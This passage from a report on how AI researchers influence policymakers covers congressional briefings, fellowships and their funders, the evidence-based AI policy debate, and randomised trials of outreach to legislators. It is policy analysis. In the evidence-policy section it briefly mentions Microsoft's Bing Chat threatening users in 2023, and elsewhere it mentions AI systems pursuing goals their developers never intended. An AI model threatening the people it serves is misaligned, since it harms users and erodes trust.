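The briefing came too late to inspire Sanders's own bill, which he had announced on 3 September, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) shows. A separate bipartisan bill was taking shape, and Semafor described a growing consensus behind it while the briefing was still being planned. IAPP names Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the negotiators, and reports that sources said their main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. If that bill passes, the briefing can at most have helped to win votes for it or change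 its details.

Sanders had used a public format in April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a panel of about 75 minutes, livestreamed from the Capitol, with Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. All four agreed that prominent warnings, such as Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Anyone can watch the video and judge their arguments, but the convener chooses the speakers in public as well as in private, and this panel included no academic who disagreed.

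The usual reason for meeting in private is to let members of Congress admit ignorance or fear without seeing it in the news, though some don't seem to need that protection. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable with executives, think-tank experts and a law professor. Representative Eli Crane asked there whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", and another member said that he had no faith in Congress to act.

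Closed meetings can also leave a written record if the conveners choose to produce one. Between September and December 2023, the Senate held nine AI Insight Forums, each with more than 20 experts and an audience of only senators and staff. The conveners then published a roadmap of priorities. Readers can learn from it what the senators concluded, but would struggle to tell which experts had persuaded them.

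### The International AI Safety Report

Governments sometimes commission the advice themselves. The main example in AI is the International AI Safety Report. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), governments commissioned the first edition at the British AI summit of 2023, and Bengio led a group of 96 experts, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. That edition appeared at the Paris summit in 2025, and the second came out in February 2026.

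The authors' job was to gather the evidence and identify where experts already agreed. They could cite work that had not passed peer review if they judged it original, important and open about its methods and limitations. This is probably sensible in a field that moves so quickly, since a study of an AI system may be out of date before a journal accepts it, but it makes readers depend more on the authors' judgement.

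A report of this kind usually arrives before officials have a particular rule in mind, so its most likely effect is on how they think. For instance, one passage records a "high-level consensus" among experts that governments should assess the marginal risk of AI models that developers release openly for others to use and modify. Marginal risk is the danger such a model adds to what people could already do without it. An official who has absorbed this idea will ask what the next open model adds to existing dangers, though it would be hard to trace that question back to the report.

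Official backing doesn't guarantee that policymakers will listen. At the Paris summit, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, told delegates that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity. His government could ignore the report without consequence, because commissioning scientific advice does not oblige anyone to follow it.

### Researchers on the staff

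Fellows get closest to policy drafting. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, places scientists in government for a year, and in 2023 it added a "rapid response" group of six for AI. One of the six, Wagstaff, had worked on machine learning at NASA and was affiliated with Oregon State University. Wagstaff interviewed with a panel on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington by the end of the month. The others included a computer scientist from Stanford, a former employee of Microsoft and Meta, and a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

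In Senator Mark Kelly's office, Wagstaff analysed AI bills, met companies and federal agencies, and trained the staff to use AI. She also listed ideas for new laws. Kelly told her which mattered most to him, and she developed one of them from scratch into a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do.

She then needed a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly. Some offices replied that Kelly sat on the wrong committee or that they were busy with another AI topic, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on 30 July 2024. It went no further in that Congress. In May 2025 they and two other senators introduced a version merged with a similar bill. The new text kept the campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money.

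This route offers the clearest case of instrumental use, since the expert wrote the bill. It is also nearly invisible from outside. The printed bill names Kelly and Rounds, and the public knows about Wagstaff's part because she gave talks about it. Any count based on such accounts misses the fellows who never give a talk. Her example also shows that drafting a bill is far from making a binding rule. Wagstaff says in the slides of a later talk, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), that there is still almost no federal regulation of AI.

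### Who pays the fellows

The main dispute about fellowships is over who funds them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards hypothetical disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

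The office can set a fellow's priorities, but the fellow still influences which ideas it considers. By Wagstaff's account, she wrote a list of ideas and Kelly decided which came first. A fellow who worries mainly about catastrophe would presumably write a different list, even without any instruction from a funder.

Another reply to the critics is that congressional offices lack expertise and will get it from someone. Wagstaff counts 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, and an office that gets no fellow may hear more from lobbyists. But the shortage also strengthens the critics' point, because if offices would welcome almost any competent scientist, whoever pays for more fellows decides which kinds of scientist Congress gets.

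Some of the funding comes from companies rather than philanthropists. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had helped to fund the AAAS group to which Wagstaff belonged. Her bill placed no requirements on AI companies. That may reflect the funders' interests or a senator's wish for a bill that could pass, and one bill isn't enough evidence to tell which.

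The shortage would let researchers test this by comparing AI bills from offices that had a fellow with those from offices that wanted one but didn't get one. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows presumably prefer offices that already share their interests, and the 36 fellows work on all kinds of science. It would still be more informative than a list of who funded whom.

### Companies in the same rooms

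AI companies brief the same committees. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings in 2026 on models that can help hackers. OpenAI said its briefing was one of several it had given to House and Senate committees that week, in addition to one at the White House. Russell lists five meetings with congressional offices in early 2023. Congress was less interested in AI then, and Russell is one professor, but a company with a Washington office can brief policymakers more often than a university group can.

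Companies also know things that academics don't. Anthropic was briefing staff about a model it had held back from general release, which few professors could have discussed first-hand. The committee's chairman said that such meetings help make sure Congress is "asking the right questions". They may, but they also give companies some influence over what Congress asks.

A sought-after executive can decline a public hearing and still meet senators privately, which a professor would be unlikely to manage. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Jensen Huang declined to testify at a public hearing on AI in June 2026 and later dined privately with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren opposes Nvidia's chip sales to China, so her guesses about Huang's motives deserve some caution.

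Companies sometimes use their access to argue for regulation. IAPP reports that OpenAI emailed several congressional offices on 9 September 2026 to ask for "foundational AI safety legislation". Academics who want the same thing may find the company a useful ally, though it may also have strong views about which duties the law should contain.

### Numbers and practical proposals

Safety researchers have had some success against this competition, and one explanation is that they offer officials what officials like. This explanation comes from a small British workshop that Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describe in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*. The 13 participants were five university researchers, four people from regulators, and four from think tanks, civil society and companies. They had met to discuss AI systems that form long relationships with users, and began the policy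 discussion by asking why the AI safety community had done so well.

They judged that it had succeeded because it produced quantitative evaluations, which officials regard as rigorous, and because it proposed specific steps, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A regulator can add such a requirement to existing testing standards without waiting for a sweeping new law.

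This is plausible, but it is the opinion of a few people, most of whom worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI. Pi and colleagues call their account a synthesis, not a group consensus. They give the UK's AI Safety Institute as their example of good quantitative work, and they also cite the founding of such institutes as evidence of the community's success. But an institute's tests can't explain why the government set it up. They accept that existing public excitement about existential risk may also have helped, and nothing in the workshop could separate the two.

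Officials like numbers, but Pi and colleagues note that critics think many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, miss credible risks. Several participants wanted qualitative evidence alongside the figures, and one had found that anecdotes made evidence more convincing. But many regulators employ few social scientists apart from economists, so a careful interview study may reach an office where nobody is trained to assess it.

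### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California came close to saying that officials should wait for measurements before they regulate. He vetoed a safety bill known as SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Bommasani and 16 other researchers similarly wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence.

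*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that basing AI policy on evidence can become a trap, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to release it. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and outside researchers could hardly supply the missing evidence themselves.

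They also worry about disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record was partly why engineers neglected warnings. A rule that requires direct evidence of harm would come too late to prevent such an accident.

Casper and colleagues then divide regulation in two. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. For process rules they think ignorance is a reason to hurry, since the rules produce the information that everyone says is missing. They list 15 such measures, among them registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection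 for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States fully had only one, a government institute for AI. (California has since passed rules of this kind.)

Casper and colleagues expect that developers may call the paperwork a burden, and answer that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They also expect the objection that the information will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

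The second answer is better than the first. We can infer little from a promise by OpenAI or Google about what the paperwork would cost a smaller firm. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" but don't estimate it. The effect on smaller firms depends largely on where a law sets its threshold.

They also accuse industry of asking for more research in order to delay, as tobacco companies did. Five of the 17 researchers who had called for evidence-based policy held positions at companies or had co-founded them, and their article did not list those ties. A note added later said that several authors had other affiliations, but gave no details. The article should have disclosed the ties, though they don't make its argument wrong. OpenAI's request for legislation in 2026 also suggests that industry doesn't always want to delay.

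SB 1047 is the best candidate for a needed rule that was delayed by demands for evidence, but people who thought the bill badly designed don't accept that it was needed, and Newsom may have cited the lack of evidence to justify a veto he had decided on for other reasons. The two groups of researchers also disagree less than the quotations suggest. The 17 applied the high standard only to highly committal policy, and they too wanted incident reporting, though they didn't say what regulators should do about it. The groups disagree mainly about rules that could stop a company from releasing a model, where one side fears acting on a guess and the other fears that there will be no proof until an accident happens.

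### Advice from a scientific society

Policymakers have no obvious place to find out what scientists think about AI. Bommasani argues that the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence, but that nobody has the job of building agreement where it doesn't yet exist. He wants NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on AI, to take on that job. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so it can claim to represent the field in a way that a panel of government nominees can't.

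His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors work towards agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting, and where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

Bommasani would start with technical questions that delay policy. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general models to run tests that reflect "the state of the art", but experts have not settled which tests those are. They also disagree about thresholds such as the one in President Biden's executive order, which applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some researchers consider that a workable proxy for danger, and others a poor one.

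Bommasani argues that it is appropriate for a scientific conference like NeurIPS to give policy advice. Many AI researchers would object that this is not a conference's role, but he points out that NeurIPS already helps to form scientific consensus through peer review and accepts papers on policy. He would also avoid ideological questions such as whether governments should regulate AI at all. Others would say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others regard it as a fairly normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better ways to measure it.

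Industry influence is a more serious problem. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. They might for a small working group, but it is hard to see how they would for a vote or survey of 16,000 people, many of whom work for the companies the advice would affect.

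Safety groups have their own reason to be wary of consensus statements. Critics of the IPCC say that the search for agreement favours expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones, and Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus statement could therefore leave out the dangers that CSER exists to study, and a minister could take the omission as reassurance.

The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, partly modeled on the IPCC, which weakens the claim that nobody else is doing the job. It would still be worth trying Bommasani's easiest proposal, in which NeurIPS would hold a debate on a contested question and survey researchers before and after the conference. The survey could show, for example, that researchers are evenly split on which safety tests to trust, which would be useful to a regulator about to write one of those tests into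 law.

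## Experiments on getting legislators to attend

Few academic groups have a senator who can bring in an audience for them. Most have to invite legislators themselves, usually by email, and an organiser with thousands of addresses can randomly vary the wording to see which version gets more replies. Invitations are therefore one of the few parts of this work that researchers have tested with a randomised experiment about AI.

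### Six emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe the experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. They direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University. They registered their plan in advance and worked with a non-partisan AI think tank. In late 2021 they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December.

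Two of the messages told a story, such as the growing rivalry between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Another two offered expert information, with neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. The last two were controls, with only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each pair, one message stressed technological and economic competition and the other AI's ethical and social effects.

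Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, clicked to register, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. Offices responded equally well to the competition and ethics versions, whichever party the legislator belonged to. This surprised the researchers because so much of the policy debate was about AI as a tool of innovation.

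The control was weak, though. A think tank's description of itself gives a busy staffer little reason to click, so a fact sheet on a new subject ought to do better. Clicks on the fact sheet also counted as engagement, so some of the extra offices may have read it and ignored the webinar.

Safety groups have another reason for caution, because neither story was about an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended. Police really did arrest Robert Williams, and a hypothetical catastrophe may not hold a legislator's attention in the same way. A safety group would have struggled to find a comparable true story in 2021, but it could now use the attack on Hugging Face.

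### Which offices responded

Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff, who presumably have more time to read unsolicited email. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were also more likely to respond.

Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. A university that judges its invitations by the number of replies will tend to serve legislatures that already have staff to read reports.

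These comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because only the choice of email each office received was random. States without AI laws in 2021 may have differed from the others in their politics or number of technology companies, and either difference might explain the extra replies.

### From percentages to offices

A 34 per cent increase could mean hundreds of additional offices or only a handful, depending on how many responded to the control. A similar mailing from the same year gives a plausible baseline. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which a university researcher emailed 6,509 state legislators in March 2021 about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. Tracking software recorded 1,220 of them (18.7 per cent) opening the email and 208 (3.2 per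 cent) clicking through to a policy brief. Sixteen asked to consult the researcher.

The table uses two assumed response rates for the control in the AI experiment, that 3.2 per cent and a more generous 10 per cent. Another assumption is that a third of the 7,300 offices, about 2,433, received each type of content.

| Content of the email | Offices engaged, if the control rate was 3.2% | Offices engaged, if the control rate was 10% |
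|---|---|---|
| Background on the think tank (control) | 78 | 243 |
| Expert information | 100 | 311 |
| Story | 104 | 326 |

On the lower assumption, expert information drew responses from 22 more offices than the control did, and stories from 26 more, or roughly one extra office for every hundred emails. The true rate was probably higher. With so few replies, chance alone would produce a gap of 22 offices about one time in ten, and Schiff and Schiff counted several kinds of response, while Purtle's team counted clicks on a single link. But even if the rate was 10 per cent, more than 2,000 of the 2,433 offices that received a story did not respond.

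Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a group that has already written a fact sheet should include it in the email, but it shouldn't expect a better email to attract a large audience.

### Stories against expert information

The gap between 28 and 34 per cent is too small to show that stories work better than facts. If the control rate was 10 per cent, a study would need about 50,000 offices in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a difference, and the country has 7,383 state legislators. Schiff and Schiff claim only that stories did as well as expert information, which is still a useful finding in a field where many people assume that legislators mainly lack technical knowledge.

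A story that gets a legislator's attention may also reduce their support for the policy it promotes. Purtle and colleagues cite a survey experiment on childcare policy in which fictional stories about affected people increased support among Democratic state legislators but reduced it among Republicans. This result is compatible with that of the AI experiment, which measured clicks and attendance rather than opinions. A safety group might use a frightening story to attract legislators to a webinar and make some of them more hostile to regulation.

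In the child maltreatment trial, some legislators received local figures and estimates of what maltreatment cost their state, while others received only national figures. The first group opened the first email more often (22.8 against 18.5 per cent), probably because the subject line mentioned the economic impact. All of the increase came from Democrats, even though Republicans had rated economic evidence as especially important in an earlier survey. Legislators' stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which emails they open.

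The extra opens brought no significant increase in clicks on the brief. The increase in opens is itself uncertain, because Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between states. Their advice to put the main finding in the email itself is still sound, because most people who open an email never click the link.

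### A scientist or a fellow politician

The sender may matter as well as the content. Pereira, Perez and colleagues tested this in *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate* with Oxford Net Zero, a university programme that, like some AI safety centres, does research and also promotes policies based on it. In April 2021 the programme emailed local politicians in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the UK and the US, inviting them to a webinar on cutting carbon emissions to net zero. Recipients opened 5,298 of the 21,932 emails delivered, about 24 per cent.

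Some of the invitations came from a British professor who had co-written a report for the IPCC, and others came from a local councillor. All had the same subject line and sender's address, so recipients found out who was writing only after opening the email. Because the professor's name could not affect who opened the invitation, the researchers could compare the people who had opened each version.

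In Europe, politicians were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link if the scientist, rather than the councillor, had invited them. The difference ranged from 0.9 points in Switzerland to 5 in Italy. The researchers had expected the councillor to do better, because politicians often take cues from one another. A US senator may still be the best person to invite other senators, because senators know each other and need each other's votes, while the councillor was a stranger to nearly everyone on the list.

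In the US, the scientist's invitation did 4.2 points worse, though chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Republicans, who were 14.7 points less likely to click when the invitation came from the scientist. But Pereira and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory, and it covers only officials who had run for office under a party label. Democrats also seemed less likely to click on the scientist's invitation, but that estimate is too uncertain to interpret.

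The most likely explanation is that climate science has become partisan in the US. The researchers can't rule out the possibility that American officials disliked advice from a European expert. They found that German politicians responded equally to a German and a British councillor, which is weak evidence against national prejudice in general but doesn't show what Americans think.

### The gap between interest and commitment

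Five days after the webinar, Oxford Net Zero emailed the politicians again with a link to join Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign in which cities pledge to reach net zero. Politicians invited by the scientist were no more likely to click the link than those invited by the councillor. If anything, they were about one percentage point less likely, with a margin of error of roughly two points.

The experiment was too small to show whether the scientist attracted people who were curious but unwilling to act. If one in ten of the additional Europeans who clicked on the invitation went on to click on the pledge, a 2.3-point increase in interest would produce a 0.23-point increase in commitment, far below what the researchers could detect. So the scientist's invitation may have had no effect on commitments, or the small effect that anyone would expect from a single email.

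The study also measured commitment only by clicks. Pereira and colleagues had planned to count pledges, but the organisation that ran the pledge website couldn't say when each one was made. They had also planned to count registrations and attendance, but most of the officials who registered used a different email address or had a staffer do it, so the researchers couldn't match them to the invitations. As a result, it is not known whether one sender brought more politicians to the webinar than the other.

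Changing the argument for action made little difference. Invitations that emphasised distant benefits attracted slightly fewer clicks than those that promised quicker ones, mainly in the US, and the timing of the benefits showed no effect on clicks on the pledge link. Local public opinion was the only detail that showed any sign of affecting pledge clicks. Some American officials received estimates of the share of adults in their area who supported regulating carbon dioxide. The figures didn't raise interest on average, but they made officials more responsive to their voters. For every five percentage points of extra local support, the chance of clicking on the invitation rose by nine points relative to officials who had received no figures. For the pledge link the rise was nearly seven points, although that estimate is less certain. British officials showed no such pattern.

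AI safety groups could likewise quote local polls about AI. This would probably work only where voters are already worried, and it would rely more on the politician's interest in re-election than on the university's knowledge of AI.

Even complete data on clicks and attendance would measure only the first step towards influence, and not very reliably. Clicks don't show whether the legislator or a staffer was reading, and some email systems block the tracking. Attendance is a better measure because it takes an hour of someone's time, but a staffer may be there to monitor an opponent's arguments, or may leave the webinar running while answering email. Trials of face-to-face briefings measure some of the later steps.

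Organisers could fix the matching problem by giving each office its own registration link, which would identify the office whoever used it. They could then check which invited offices later introduced a bill. But an invitation has too little effect on attendance for that to reveal much. If a story brings in 26 more offices, as on the lower assumption above, and one in ten of those sponsors a bill because of the webinar, that would add two or three bills among 2,433 offices, too few for any statistical test to detect reliably.

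### After ChatGPT

The AI webinar took place eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, and few legislators can still regard the subject as new. Virginia Commonwealth University counts nearly 900 AI bills in state legislatures from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed. For 2025 alone, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) counts 1,136 bills, of which 136 were enacted, though the two counts may define an AI bill differently.

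State legislation on AI since 2021 could reduce the response to an invitation, because legislators in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive in 2021. It could also increase the response, because legislators who must soon vote on an AI bill have a better reason to attend than those who are just curious. The 2021 data can't show which effect is larger.

The finding that both parties responded alike to the two framings is the most likely to be out of date. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how a new issue becomes partisan. They describe early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan but ask, in light of later developments, whether it will stay that way. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, a professor's name on the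 invitation could start to put off Republicans.

*The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) cites earlier work which found that legislators largely can't tell machine-written messages from human ones. A small student group or a lobbyist can now use AI to write a different story for every district in an afternoon. Staff may respond by ignoring all email from strangers. A personal introduction would then matter more than whether a message uses stories or facts.

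Some of the same researchers have run newer experiments. Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on two experiments about generative AI in political outreach, and another on a conjoint experiment about AI governance in South Korea's National Assembly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. This can show which AI rules legislators prefer, but not whether they would attend a webinar about them.

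Repeating the 2021 experiment would be the most direct way to find out which of its findings still hold, and a safety group that was already planning a webinar could do it for little extra money. The group could add a seventh email, about an AI system that did something its developers had not intended, and see whether legislators respond to it as readily as they did to the one about a wrongful arrest.

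## Randomised trials of briefings, meetings and training

Researchers have randomised invitations to a webinar about AI, but the main trials of what experts achieve once a policymaker is listening concern child welfare, veterans' benefits, university funding and local taxes. Their results apply to AI safety groups only as far as the conditions match, and those conditions were often much more favourable than the ones an academic would face when arguing for rules on AI companies.

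### Introducing researchers to congressional offices

Crowley and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers with congressional offices that work on children and families. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for evidence. The full trial took place in the 116th Congress, which began in January 2019. The team randomised 96 offices and 226 researchers separately, which let it measure the programme's effect on each group.

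A member of the programme's team first meets a staffer from a congressional office, often in person, to ask about the office's priorities and what evidence would help. The team then groups researchers by expertise, trains them in how Congress works and how to avoid lobbying, and matches a few of them with each office. It arranges a meeting and makes the introductions, after which the office can ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness or comments on a draft bill. Offices in the control group received only research material that was already public, and researchers in the control group got a standard training course.

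*Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, an ethnographic study of the trial, describes how the training departed from its original plan. The study's lead researcher moved to the Washington area and sat in on 24 meetings between researchers and staffers. The training began as six compulsory sessions, but researchers struggled to find the time, so the team made the sessions optional and replaced the live lectures with recordings. According to one team member, most of the researchers never watched the recordings. Researchers and team members thought the in-person preparation just before the meetings helped most.

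Staffers liked getting data and free access to paywalled journal articles. Some found the meetings confusing, and one suggestion was to send the topics in advance so the right person could attend. Crowley's team tested the whole package, so the trial can't show which part worked, but it probably wasn't the videos. A safety group with a small budget might do better to pay someone to arrange meetings and prepare the speakers than to build an online course.

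### What changed in the offices

After the meetings, staff in participating offices valued research as a way of understanding issues (conceptual use) 7 per cent more highly than the control group did. They did not value instrumental or tactical use any more highly. On a five-point scale, a 7 per cent difference would be a little over a quarter of a point if the control group averaged four.

That result is fragile. Even if the programme had no effect, a difference this clear would appear by chance on at least one of three independent measures about one time in nine. The survey also measured how much staff valued research, not whether they used it.

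The bills are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the programme. In the six months after it began, the offices introduced 2,029 bills. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those 405 contained research language. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the intervention offices than of the control offices introduced a bill with such language. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial.

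The trial's figure of "23.30% more" fits a difference in percentage points better than a relative increase. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by two of the trial's authors, repeats the figures of 96 offices and 7 per cent. It describes the intervention offices as "more than 20% more likely" to write bills with research language, which sounds like a relative increase. However, the trial paper's percentages only work out to whole offices if the total is 92 (92.39 per cent, for instance, is 85 of 92), so four offices probably dropped out of the analysis. By the same arithmetic, 60 of the 92 introduced a bill with research language. The ethnographic study lists 47 participating policymakers by party. If those were the intervention offices, 36 of 47 against 24 of 45 gives a gap of 23.3 points and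 a total of 60.

On that reading, the programme led about eleven more offices to introduce a bill that mentions research, which is a large effect for a few meetings.

(Accounts of the trial's size also differ. The ethnographic study gives 40 offices and 30 researchers in each group, and Long, Green and colleagues, in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, describe a survey of 80 congressional staff. These may be counts from an earlier stage or from one part of the trial.)

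The programme also affected the researchers. Those in the control group engaged with policymakers less as the trial went on and came to see engagement as less valuable for their own work, while those in the programme roughly kept up their engagement and came to value it more. A safety group that wants its technical researchers to keep talking to Congress may therefore need to keep arranging those conversations.

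### Research language and better law

A bill that mentions research isn't necessarily better. Crowley's team counted references to evidence, summaries of studies, statistical results and calls for new research. Suppose one AI bill directs an agency to study whether developers should report serious incidents, and another requires developers to report them within fifteen days but cites no research. Only the first would count as using research, although most safety groups would prefer the second.

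A sponsor can also choose studies that support a position they have already taken. An analysis of 25 years of American policy documents, reported by The Journalist's Resource, found very little overlap between the research that Democrats and Republicans cite. If both parties cite more research, they may only be using it tactically more often.

The measure also depends on how research language is defined. About 27 per cent of the child and family bills in the trial contained it. The article in Issues in Science and Technology used a list of keywords and found evidence language in 70 per cent of bills in 2017, up from 59 per cent in 1993. The bills cover different subjects, but so large a gap suggests that a broad enough list will find research language almost anywhere.

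According to the same article, however, federal bills on behavioural health that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. The citations may still have contributed nothing, because experienced members with good staff probably both cite more research and pass more bills. The trial could have tested whether citations help a bill pass only by following its 108 bills to enactment, and there would have been few laws to compare.

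### Fifteen minutes on four bills

A trial in a state legislature came closer to measuring whether information changes a politician's position. Zelizer's doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), describes how he joined a legislature in the American South as an intern for its veterans caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He told the Niskanen Center that the caucus readily agreed because he worked for free (*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, 2022).

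In 2015 Zelizer offered briefings to 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, and all 76 accepted. He had prepared one-page reports on 16 pending bills. For each legislator he drew four at random and spent about fifteen minutes going through them, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Since every legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, he could compare how the same person acted on bills with and without a briefing.

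Zelizer measured cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly signs another member's bill. Legislators cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills he had not briefed them on and 13.5 per cent of those he had. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), the published article, reports this as a 60 per cent increase over the baseline. The 304 short discussions produced about 16 additional signatures. Zelizer summarises this as one cosponsor gained for every 20 legislators briefed on a given bill. Each meeting covered four bills, so he gained roughly one signature for every five legislators he met.

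Legislators seem to have learned something from Zelizer's briefings, rather than just being reminded that the bills existed. The briefings had nearly the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as on the rest (5.2). A reminder alone should have made little difference to bills that reached the floor, because everybody hears about those.

Zelizer's briefings on one bill included the fact that it contained a serious drafting error. Judging by his percentages, 16 of the 21 legislators he had briefed on the bill voted for it, compared with 51 of the 55 he had not briefed. He finds it reassuring that legislators care whether a bill is well made. However, the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have not voted for the bill because of an error it no longer contained. Because Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing that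 it was unusual, and had briefed only 21 legislators on it, the result suggests a possible risk of briefings but does not establish one.

The briefings mainly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer estimated that inclination from how often each legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. The briefing made little difference to legislators who rarely agreed with the sponsor, but at an average level of agreement it raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. More information therefore widened the gap in cosponsorship between supporters and sceptics, even though both received the same neutral page.

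### Officemates and opposing parties

Zelizer returned in 2016 to see whether the information spread. Most of the legislators shared office suites, where their assistants sat together in a common room and talked all day. A legislator whose officemate had received a briefing was also more likely to cosponsor the bill. Zelizer's dissertation put this indirect effect at nearly 80 per cent of the direct one, and he later put it at about 60 per cent. On either estimate, counting only the people briefed would understate a briefing's reach. Zelizer expects information to spread much less this way on prominent or contested issues, where legislators are already better informed.

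A third experiment was more like a seminar than a briefing. First-term legislators in a bipartisan caucus discussed bills that they had drawn at random. Discussion raised cosponsorship among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's by an estimated 4.4 points, but the estimate is based on only 25 bills and its margin of error includes no effect. The result is still worth following up because discussion seemed to reduce disagreement, whereas the one-to-one briefings had widened it. A safety group worried that AI will become partisan might prefer a seminar with legislators from both parties to separate office visits.

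### The same facts from an advocate

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that the 2016 experiment also varied who delivered the information. The researchers randomly assigned 81 legislators to meet a caucus staffer, an outside advocate or, as a control group, neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues. He had interned in the legislature and knew many members, some of whom he interviewed on his public access television show. He and the staffer gave the same information, briefing each legislator they met on four of 16 bills.

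| | Staffer | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators assigned | 29 | 24 |
| Legislators met | 25 (86%) | 22 (92%) |
| Pairs of one legislator and one bill | 116 | 96 |
| Intention-to-treat effect on cosponsorship | About +4 points | None detectable |
| Additional cosponsorships this implies | About 5 | None |

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of assigning a legislator to a briefing, whether or not the meeting took place. The staffer's 4-point effect includes the four legislators he never met, because dropping them would bring back a selection effect. If assignment had no effect on those four, the average effect on the legislators he did meet was 4 divided by 25/29, or about 4.6 points.

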